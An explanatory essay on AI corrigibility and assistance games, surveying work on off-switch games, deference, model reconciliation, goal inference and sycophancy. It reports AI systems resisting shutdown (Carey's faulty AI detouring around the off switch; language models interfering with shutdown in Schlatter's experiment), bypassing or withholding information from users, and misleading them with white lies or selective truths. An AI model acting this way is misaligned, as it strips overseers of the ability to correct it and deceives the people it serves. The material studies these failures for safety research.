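Obedience can also fail when the AI thinks the person is almost always right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer has made a mistake in the AI's reward function.

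The AI can take a safe route, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one. The risky route is actually worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only she knows which. Its value is therefore either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. In that case, the AI thinks the risky route is worth $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54, and it doesn't know that its code might contain an error.

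The faulty AI prefers the risky route whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the code is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, in which case she loses 50. This possibility alone gives her an expected loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

Carey then adds a point on the risky route where the person can tell the AI to shut down. This doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the AI calculates that continuing is worth at least 2, whatever $\theta$ is. The AI assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time, but no value of $\theta$ would make shutting down the best choice, so it has to treat her instruction as one of her rare mistakes.

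An AI's belief that a person rarely makes mistakes protects her ability to correct it only if the AI considers it possible that she has a good reason to say stop. If it saw no such reason and assumed she never made mistakes, it would treat her order as impossible, and its response would depend on how its programmers had handled such cases. If it allowed even a tiny chance of error, it could explain the order as a mistake.

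The person does better if the programmers make the AI shut down on command, whatever it calculates. She can order the safe route first, then order a shutdown. A working AI takes the safe route and earns 1. A faulty AI takes the risky route and shuts down partway, which earns 0. On average, she earns 0.9.

The problem returns if the AI can get around the point where she gives the command. The faulty AI believes that a sensible person would never shut it down, but it also knows that she occasionally makes mistakes, so it takes the detour to avoid being shut down by mistake. Modelling her errors directly causes the harm here, since an AI that expected no mistakes would have had no reason to avoid her.

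Carey considers two ways of removing the incentive. The first gives the AI a reward of 100 for shutting down. The AI then shuts down on command, but an AI without the fault also seeks shutdown and achieves nothing. The second gives the AI, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if the detour reduces the AI's reward by 0.01 but fails if the detour increases it by 0.01, perhaps because the AI can use the button's parts for something else.

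Any design can fail if its programmers build it wrongly, so the example doesn't prove that assistance games are worse than the alternatives. Carey argues that a shutdown command is safer if it depends only on one small, carefully checked piece of code than if it also requires a correct model of everything the person might want.

### An AI with nothing left to learn

A well-built AI can also stop deferring because it has learned a lot. In the earlier example, the AI was 80% sure that the action was good and would wait as long as the person's error rate was below one third. At 95% confidence it waits only if her error rate is below about 10%, at 99% below 2%, and at 99.9% below 0.2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it expects to learn from her. That may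 be acceptable if it has learned her values correctly. If it hasn't, she will find it hardest to correct once it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, that a robot with no doubt about the action's value has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues show that when the person's rationality is limited, the AI stays under her control only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. They add that standard neural networks don't do this, because they give a single best estimate.

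A person can also lose control of an AI that thinks she is perfectly sensible but underestimates how much she is trying to tell it. In the main example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. She wants both blocks beside the stack, but the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that she wants one beside it and one on top. She puts her block beside the stack. She might have started with either position if she wanted one of each, so the robot's probability for her true goal rises only from 25% to 40%, and it puts the last block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put the last one beside the stack. She gets the shape she doesn't want whichever move she makes, as long as the robot begins with less than a one-third probability for her true goal.

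The proposed solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her move with its reaction in mind. A block at the side then becomes a clear signal, and the robot does what she wants whatever it believed at the start. But Milli and Dragan found that robots that expect to be taught can misread people who aren't teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that such robots are at least more responsive, so people have more control over what happens. This reply is less convincing for people who make mistakes, because the theory assumes someone who knows her goal and hardly ever slips, and it makes the robot certain after a single block. If she put that block in the wrong place by accident, the robot would be certain of the wrong shape.

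The original result also depends on the game lasting one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two plans. It proposes one, and she orders it to switch off. Her order shows that this plan is bad, but the other might be worth 10 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, and the robot can't find out while it is off. A robot that only maximises her reward would stay on and propose the other plan. It doesn't carry out the plan she rejected, so this is much milder than bypassing her. A third answer, "not that, but stay on", could also avoid the problem, because an order to switch off would then mean that she didn't want the other plan either.

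The argument for waiting also assumes that asking takes none of her time or attention. If each question takes time and attention worth 5 to her, waiting in the original example is worth 3 even when she never makes a mistake, so the AI acts without asking. She might prefer this for small decisions, since few people want an assistant that asks permission before picking up each plate.

### When the AI just knows something she doesn't

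The AI can have a reason to bypass a person who reasons perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

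| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she can't tell which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average result across both versions is 1. The pair do better if the AI runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. Its waiting then tells her which code she is approving, and the average result rises to 1.75. The AI acts without asking in some cases to make the cases where it does ask more informative, even though it has no doubts about her judgement.

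Garber and colleagues prove that if the user knows everything the AI knows, there is a best plan in which the AI always waits for her decision. If the AI knows everything the user knows, there is a best plan in which it never waits. Both results hold even if neither the user nor the AI knows the whole situation. The second would apply to an AI that saw everything its user saw and much more.

Garber and colleagues show that telling her more, or the AI less, can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if she knows only the first digit. If she knows the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of the two types of code without asking. The extra information raises the average result from 1 to 1.33. It helps more when the AI asks only about the other type of code, because she can then approve or refuse that type correctly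 for each version.

These plans require her to draw conclusions from the fact that the AI has asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this and judges only by what she sees. The AI can also defer to her less when she is better informed, and in some games the extra information makes the overall result worse. An AI working with such a person could have a reason to withhold information from her.

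### Using her beliefs to decide whether to stop

Demski claims that policy alignment would make an AI more corrigible, because the AI would judge its own plans by the person's beliefs. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it turns out well and −20 if it doesn't, and the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of turning out well. The person would put the chance at 40%, even after hearing how confident the AI is, and she thinks she decides wrongly 10% of the time. By her beliefs, acting is worth −8, switching off is worth 0 and waiting for her decision is worth 2.4, so the AI waits. The AI's confidence in its own estimate doesn't change this, which is why it also holds back in Demski's example of a plan that only the AI expects to succeed.

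The protection depends on what she believes about herself and the AI. If she accepted the 80% and thought she was wrong 40% of the time, then by her own beliefs waiting would be worth 3.2 and acting would be worth 4. A policy-aligned AI would then bypass her. She would have agreed to this beforehand, but that won't help her if her trust is misplaced.

The AI could also misjudge her beliefs. If it is sure that she approves of a plan and she tells it to stop, it can dismiss the order as a slip, as Carey's faulty AI did. Under policy alignment, the AI's confidence about the world no longer gives it a reason to ignore her, but its confidence about her still can.

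### Making shutdown a separate priority

The other approach is to stop the AI's opinion of the person from affecting whether it obeys a shutdown order. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the AI five separate goals: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that doing the task better can never make up for failing to defer.

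In the original example, the task is worth between −20 and 20. If the AI also gets 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without asking, and we ignore the other three goals, then at $e = 0.5$ waiting is worth 100 + 2 and acting is worth −100 + 4. The AI waits, as it would at any value of $e$. Nayebi proves that in a single round an AI with suitable weights always waits, however the information is divided between it and the person, and even if the person often decides wrongly. This deals with Garber and colleagues' file-deletion problem, but the AI gives up the extra 0.75 it could have earned by acting alone.

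The AI can still model her beliefs when it works out what she wants. It can cancel the order from the noodle bar and still remember that she likes noodles. The case for belief modelling doesn't require the AI to use that model to decide whether to follow her instructions.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a shutdown instruction needs lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. With ordinary finite rewards, an important enough task could always justify ignoring the instruction.

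Such a priority is much easier to state than to train a model to follow. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were warned that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to put first. The experiment shows that stating a priority doesn't ensure that models follow it, though it doesn't show that the models thought anyone was mistaken.

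Nayebi allows for goals that the AI has learned imperfectly. In a single round, the chance that it lies, fails to wait or does something irreversible is at most proportional to the errors in what it has learned. The conditions of a second theorem, for many rounds, can be met only if the AI cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one. Even then, the limit on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round. For an AI that plans ahead, the single-round result is more useful.

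Deferring to someone doesn't guarantee that she benefits. Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can do harm on average and an incorrigible one can do good. In the original example, when the true chance of a good outcome is 0.4 and her decisions are coin tosses, the AI that always waits leaves her 4 worse off on average. When the chance is 0.8, the AI that bypasses her leaves her 4 better off.

Nayebi's guarantee that the person benefits depends on the assumptions that switching the AI off is not harmful on average and that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person switches the AI off whenever her evidence, including what the AI has told her, makes its plan look worse than shutdown. A person who misunderstands that evidence may approve a harmful plan, and an AI that always defers to her will carry it out.

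## Telling the person instead of working around them

Assuming correctness, belief modelling and belief adoption all treat the woman's beliefs about the shops as fixed. An AI that can talk could instead ask her which dish she wants, or tell her that the corner shop has switched to curry. If the AI is right about the shop and she believes what it tells her, they now agree about the shops, and all three approaches lead to the same dinner.

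### What a question is worth

In the ten-meal example, belief modelling scored $200p-100$ on average, where $p$ was the probability that the woman wanted noodles and hadn't heard about the new menu. If the AI is 80% sure of this, it can expect to score 60. If it asks her first and she answers correctly, it gets all ten meals right and scores 100. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the trouble it causes her is worth less than 40 points, the value of four good dinners. Saying which of two dishes she wants is surely much less trouble than that.

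If an AI has $N$ meals to order and would otherwise act on the likelier explanation, asking the question is worth $20N\min(p,\,1-p)$. With ten meals to order, asking is worth 72 if the AI is 64% sure and 10 if it is 95% sure. With one meal to order and 80% confidence, it is worth only 4. An assistant therefore gains most from asking early, when it knows little about the person and still has many decisions to make.

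The value of asking also depends on how often she is right. If the AI is 80% sure and she gives the right answer 90% of the time, the AI scores 80 by following her answer, so asking is worth 20. If she is right only 80% of the time, her answer is no better than the AI's guess, so asking is worth nothing.

The AI also has to ask about the food rather than the shop. If it asks "Shall I order from the corner shop?", she may say yes because she expects noodles, and the AI still won't know which food she wants. "Noodles or curry?" works better because she can answer it correctly whatever she believes about the shops.

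Telling her about the menu helps her for longer, since she can use the information when she goes out without the AI. But it only helps if the AI is right. Suppose the listing is wrong and she passed the shop this morning. If the AI says the shop sells curry now, it might talk her out of a true belief, and then nobody is left to notice the error. It would do better to ask first what she expects to find there, because it might learn from her answer that its listing is out of date.

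### Explaining a plan by correcting a belief

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have studied when a robot should tell people things. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticised earlier systems for explaining a plan entirely in terms of the robot's own model, and compared such explanations to a soliloquy. A person with a different model of the task may follow every step and still think the plan is a bad one. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that the robot instead suggest changes to the person's model until the plan looks best to her too.

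Write $M_R$ for the robot's model, $M_H$ for the person's, and $\pi^*$ for a plan that is optimal in $M_R$. An explanation consists of some facts to add, $\varepsilon^+$, and some to remove, $\varepsilon^-$, such that $\pi^*$ is also optimal in

$$M_H^* = (M_H \setminus \varepsilon^-) \cup \varepsilon^+$$

The robot searches through possible explanations for one that works, usually preferring the shortest.

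In the noodle story, suppose the AI plans to take the woman to the noodle bar. In her model, the corner shop sells noodles and the bar doesn't exist. The AI only needs to tell her that there is a noodle bar no further from her home than the shop. Going there is then one of the best plans in her model, so the AI has explained its plan without mentioning the curry. If the bar were a little further away, the AI would have to tell her about the corner shop as well.

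So the shortest explanation corrects only the mistakes that stand in the way of the plan. This saves time, but she may still walk to the corner for noodles next week. Several explanations can also be the same length. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently, and calls for more research on how to choose between them.

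Most of this research assumes that the robot already knows what the person believes. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, let the robot find out through a conversation. The robot first proposes its plan without explanation. The person can accept the plan, point out a step she thinks is impossible, offer a shorter plan of her own, or reply that something in the explanation doesn't apply to her model. The robot then works out which of her beliefs would produce that reply, and tries the shortest explanations first.

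The paper's example is a puzzle with toy blocks. Block A is on top of block B, and the task is to put B on top of A. The robot has a four-step plan: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack it on A. The person thinks one step is enough because she believes B can go on A as long as nothing is on A. The robot tells her that it has to be holding B first. She then suggests picking up B and stacking it, which takes two steps. The robot replies that it can't pick up B while something is on it, and she accepts the robot's plan.

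She still has a false belief about what it takes to lift one block off another. The robot can't detect this mistake because it doesn't affect her best plan for this puzzle. In a second puzzle it does, so the robot finds and corrects it. An AI that helps someone every day would presumably also find her mistakes one at a time, as they begin to matter.

Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful and that the person's model approximates the robot's, so only the robot makes corrections. If the woman said she had seen noodles on the menu this morning, their robot would have to treat this as another error to fix. A real assistant should be prepared to find that its own model needs changing.

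### Wishes that went without saying

False beliefs also affect what people think they need to mention. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot would use the nearest tea leaves, which are stale ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants the good leaves but doesn't say so. He does describe how he expects the robot to make the tea, by fetching a ladder, climbing up to the good leaves and taking them down.

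The robot can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. It can still learn from his plan, because it can work out what the plan would achieve if his beliefs were true. Let $G_H$ be the goal he stated, $G^*$ the goal he really has, and $S_H$ everything that would be true at the end of his plan according to his own model. Then

$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S_H$$

He wants at least a cup of tea, and at most everything he expected to be true when it was ready. That includes good leaves in the tea and a ladder standing next to the cupboard. If the robot can bring about all of $S_H$ in some other way, it does so without needing to ask. If it can't, it has to find out which parts he cares about.

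Asking him "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because his omissions come from how he pictures the task. He would never think to tell the robot to make the tea with water, since he can't imagine tea made any other way. But he can easily answer if the robot asks whether he would mind tea made without water.

To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact $f$ is to be part of his goal:

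$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi_H)$ is the number of steps in his plan, $C(\pi_f)$ is the number he believes he would need to get tea and make $f$ true, and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter like $\alpha$. Suppose his plan has five steps and $\beta$ is 1. If he only wanted tea, two steps would have been enough, so a fact that any cup of tea would make true gets a weight of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. If he wanted good leaves and thought they were out of reach, he needed all five steps, so good leaves get a weight of 1. This is noisy rationality again, applied inside the user's model instead of the robot's.

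The ladder also gets a high weight, because the plan would make just as much sense for someone who wanted the robot to use a ladder, so the robot has to ask. It stops asking when it has a plan that covers everything he has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when he insists on something it can't do. Making tea is a simple task, but over ten runs of that example the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and at most eight.

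The robot did better on larger problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan took 25 problems from planning competitions, deleted part of the goal from each, and gave a simulated user a faulty model of the actions. In 13 problems, the robot found a suitable plan without asking any questions. In the hardest, it asked about 29 of 55 possible questions on average. It avoided the fewest questions in the toy-block problems, which had only a few facts to ask about. In one of those, it asked an average of 6.4 out of 7.

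#### When no reward function works in both models

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) apply the same idea to people who write reward functions. They assume a person starts with expectations about what the AI will do, such as reaching one place and staying out of another. She then picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour if the world worked as she thinks it does. The reward function is misspecified if an AI that maximises it in the real world could violate her expectations.

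They prove that sometimes no reward function can satisfy her expectations in both models. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward function that looks right to her makes the robot press the switch she thinks is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. So there is no single true reward function for the AI to recover, even though what she wants is clear.

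The example works only because the reward depends on the action the robot takes in each state, and the robot can't act once it has reached an end state. The supervisor can therefore reward only which switch the robot presses. If she could reward being in the safe state, one reward function would work in both models. So the proof, though valid, shows how much harm can come from rewarding a means instead of an end. If the corner shop changes its menu, a reward for eating noodles still works, but a reward for walking to the shop doesn't. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite earlier evidence that people do write their ideas about how to do a task into the reward function, so the problem arises in practice.

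Their solution is to use her reward function to infer her expectations, then discard it. The robot works out every plan that would be optimal under her reward function and her model, then makes two lists. The first contains the states that none of the plans visits. Any state she wants the robot to avoid must be on this list, because otherwise her reward function would have looked wrong to her. The second contains the states that all of the plans visit, which must include everywhere she wants the robot to go.

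Both lists are too long, since she doesn't care about most of the states on them. The robot first looks for a plan that works in the real world, avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it looks for the plan that comes closest and asks her about the states where that plan falls short. Suppose a moving walkway she doesn't know about crosses a square that none of her routes would touch. The robot asks, "Do I need to avoid this square?" If she says no, the robot takes the square off the list and tries again.

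In simulations on grids of up to 144 squares, the robot averaged five questions or fewer in 17 of 20 settings, and 14 in the worst. It took less than four minutes even on the largest grid. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the person's reward function as a clue to one true reward function and asks no questions. Its plans violated about one to six of the person's expectations on average. The method that asks questions is guaranteed to violate none, but only because it knows the person's model exactly and always gets true answers.

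#### Choosing what to ask first

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, assume that the AI has only a range of possible models of what the person believes. In their example, a tourist asks how to get to the art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may want to see both, but she has no reason to say so, because she thinks every route goes past them.

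Tulli and colleagues use the term "bottleneck" for a place that every route must pass through. To check whether the river is a bottleneck in one of the tourist's possible models, the AI imagines a small reward for reaching the museum and a large penalty for crossing the river. If some route still has a positive total, she can avoid the river, so it isn't a bottleneck. There may be infinitely many possible models, but bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are to succeed, so the AI has finitely many cases to check.

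It then tries to plan a route through every bottleneck it has found. If it can't, it asks about them in the order that keeps the expected cost of questions lowest. Writing $\mathcal{B}$ for the places it hasn't asked about and $\mathcal{K}$ for those she has said she wants, the expected cost of starting with place $s$ is

$$Q(s) = C(s) + P(s \in \mathcal{I})\,V(\mathcal{B}\setminus\{s\},\, \mathcal{K}\cup\{s\}) + P(s \notin \mathcal{I})\,V(\mathcal{B}\setminus\{s\},\, \mathcal{K})$$

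where $C(s)$ is the cost of the question, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of places she secretly wants to visit, and $V$ is the expected cost of any further questions.

Suppose the museum closes soon and the AI has time for the river or the centre but not both. It thinks there is a 90% chance that she wants to see the river and a 20% chance that she wants to see the centre, and it wants to ask as few questions as possible. If it asks about the river first, she will probably say yes, and it will have to ask about the centre too, for an average of 1.9 questions. If it asks about the centre first, she will probably say no, and it can take her past the river without asking about it, for an average of 1.2 questions. It should therefore ask first about the place she probably doesn't care about.

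The method finds only wishes she thought were bound to come true. If she also wants to stop for ice cream but forgot to say so, the AI won't ask about it.

### When she has heard and still insists

Sometimes the AI tells the person about her mistake and she doesn't change her mind. Suppose it tells the woman that the corner shop sells curry now, and she says she still wants to go there. In the earlier calculation, after seeing her first walk to the corner, the AI thought there was a 64% chance that she wanted noodles. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that she believes what it tells her, her insistence lowers this to about 44%. An AI that uses belief modelling should now take her to the shop, because she has probably heard about the curry and wants it.

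This is a good reason for the AI to speak before it interprets someone's choice as a mistake. Even then, it can't be sure what she wants, because she may not have believed what it told her.

Complying may be better even when the AI is certain that she is wrong. If it brings her noodles against her instructions, she gets a dinner worth 10 instead of −10, but she may be annoyed enough to stop using it. If nine more dinners depend on the AI, each worth 10 to her, overriding her is worthwhile only if the chance that she stops using it is below about 22%. Complying also lets her learn from one bad dinner that the listing was right, so she may believe the AI next time.

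That argument is weaker when someone else would suffer the harm. If Alice repeats her order for penicillin after Bob has reminded her of Charlie's allergy, she may well know about a newer test. But Bob should ask her about it before giving Charlie the drug, because if she is wrong, Charlie would suffer permanent harm.

For small matters, explaining can take more time than it saves. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a robot's plan more explicable the more closely it matches what an observer expects. A robot can make its behaviour less puzzling by explaining itself or by acting as people expect. If a shortcut would save the woman two minutes but the AI would need three to convince her it exists, the AI might as well take her the usual way. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robots, by contrast, try to produce the results a person expects by methods that may look nothing like what she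 had in mind.

### Manufactured consent

The main objection to this is that an AI allowed to change people's beliefs can get them to agree to almost anything. An AI that only models the woman's beliefs may order her the wrong dinner, but she can see the mistake and complain. If an AI can persuade her that the wrong dinner is the right one, she won't complain. It could also talk her out of switching it off in the same way.

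In model reconciliation, an explanation succeeds when the robot's plan is optimal in the person's updated model, whether or not the update is true. Researchers have to add truth as a separate rule. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives an example of what can happen without that rule. After an earthquake, a rescuer is taking a roundabout route through a damaged building, and a teammate who has only the original floor plan asks why. A true explanation would have to mention rubble in several places. The rescuer could explain the whole route more quickly with a white lie, by saying that a certain door is blocked.

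A robot that looked for the shortest explanation, whether or not it was true, would choose the lie, because the lie is shorter. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make her eat healthily. Suppose it falsely says that both shops are closed, and she orders a salad. Given what she now believes, the salad is her best choice, and she may even be grateful. Because she agreed on the basis of a lie, her consent is no evidence that the assistant treated her properly.

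The AI could also mislead her without lying. Suppose the noodle bar is close to her home but has an hour's wait. If the AI mentions only the distance, everything it says is true and she agrees to go, but she would have chosen differently if she had known about the wait. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this, and a preference for short explanations makes such omissions more likely.

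A better test is whether she would make the same choice if she knew everything relevant that the AI knows. The AI can leave out the curry when it recommends a noodle bar that is just as close, because hearing about the curry would only strengthen her reasons for going. It has to mention the wait, because that could change her choice. But the AI has to estimate what she would choose, and if it is wrong about her tastes, it could leave out something that matters to her.

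An assistant that tells her about the menu only when this steers her towards the noodle bar is manipulating her, even if each statement is true and complete enough on the day. An honest assistant would tell her either way. We can't tell these assistants apart from a single conversation, but a developer could by changing the facts in a simulation and checking whether the AI still mentions them.

Another sign is whether the method would still work if she knew about it. The AI can say, "I'm telling you about the menu because I think you want noodles", and the information is just as useful to her. The white lie about the closed shops stops working once she hears the reason for it, and so do flattery and false urgency, which can change what she does without telling her anything about the shops.

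Even an AI that passes all these tests will unintentionally mislead her if its listing is out of date. It should tell her where the information comes from and how old it is, so she can compare it with what she saw this morning. This matters more when the AI advises many people, because it can give them all the same mistake. Without it, their mistakes would differ, and someone would probably notice that the shop was still selling noodles.

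### Telling the people who train the AI

Developers can also correct the beliefs of the people whose judgements train an AI. Lang and Forré try to account for an evaluator's false beliefs after she gives feedback. Informing her beforehand may be simpler, since labellers prefer different actions when they are given a different impression of an agent's abilities. The same research includes a proof of a limit on how bad the trained agent can be, which depends on how far the labellers' beliefs are from an ideal set.

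In simulations, telling labellers to imagine that the agent will do everything perfectly often led to worse results. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a cliff, worth 10 if it doesn't slip, or a long path worth 7. A labeller who expects no slips prefers the short path. But if the robot slips 20% of the time and a fall is worth -30, the short path is worth only 2 on average. A labeller who knows this will prefer the long path. She has a better idea of what the robot can do, but her goal is the same and nobody has told her what to prefer.

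Some researchers go further and design interfaces and training that lead people to choose in the way the learning algorithm assumes, without changing what they ultimately value. As described earlier, Marklund and Van Roy's method goes wrong when people judge clips by cumulative advantage. A developer could address this by teaching labellers to count only what happens within each clip. But an interface designed to change people's answers might also change answers that were right.

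Labellers who aren't well informed can teach an assistant to agree with their mistakes, which is known as sycophancy. Suppose a labeller is 90% sure that the corner shop sells noodles, and scores each reply by how likely she thinks it is to be true. A reply that agrees with her gets 0.9 and a correction gets 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers the reply that agrees about 69% of the time, so training makes corrections less common. If the correction comes with a photo of the new menu that makes her 90% sure it is right, she prefers the correction about 69% of the time instead. An assistant trained by people who can check its claims should therefore be less sycophantic.

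### Robots that know when to step in

An AI that corrected every false belief would be exhausting to live with. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot can tell which false beliefs matter. The robot watches people in simulated homes and should step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal is stopping them from finishing what they are doing. If someone is wrong about where the apples are but isn't looking for one, the robot should do nothing.

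General-purpose models rarely stepped in. GPT-5.4 correctly held back in 99.5% of the episodes where nobody needed help, but stepped in at the right time in only 10.6% of those where somebody did. It completed 3.8% of the tasks, the best result of any general-purpose model in the test. One of the other models did nothing in any episode, so it scored 100% for not interrupting people and averaged 50% across the two kinds of episode.

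Zhang and colleagues' system, MindClaw, keeps a table that lists where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. When the two differ, it checks whether the difference is hindering the person before it acts. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes where someone needed help, and completed 14.4% of the tasks. Without the table it completed none. Newer models may do better, but keeping a separate record of what a person believes helped this system.

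The robot in this test usually helps by acting rather than talking. In one example, David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. If he just wants to eat it, that is probably the quickest way to help. But if the household now keeps its apples in the refrigerator, he would be better off being told, because otherwise he will need the robot's help the next time he wants one.
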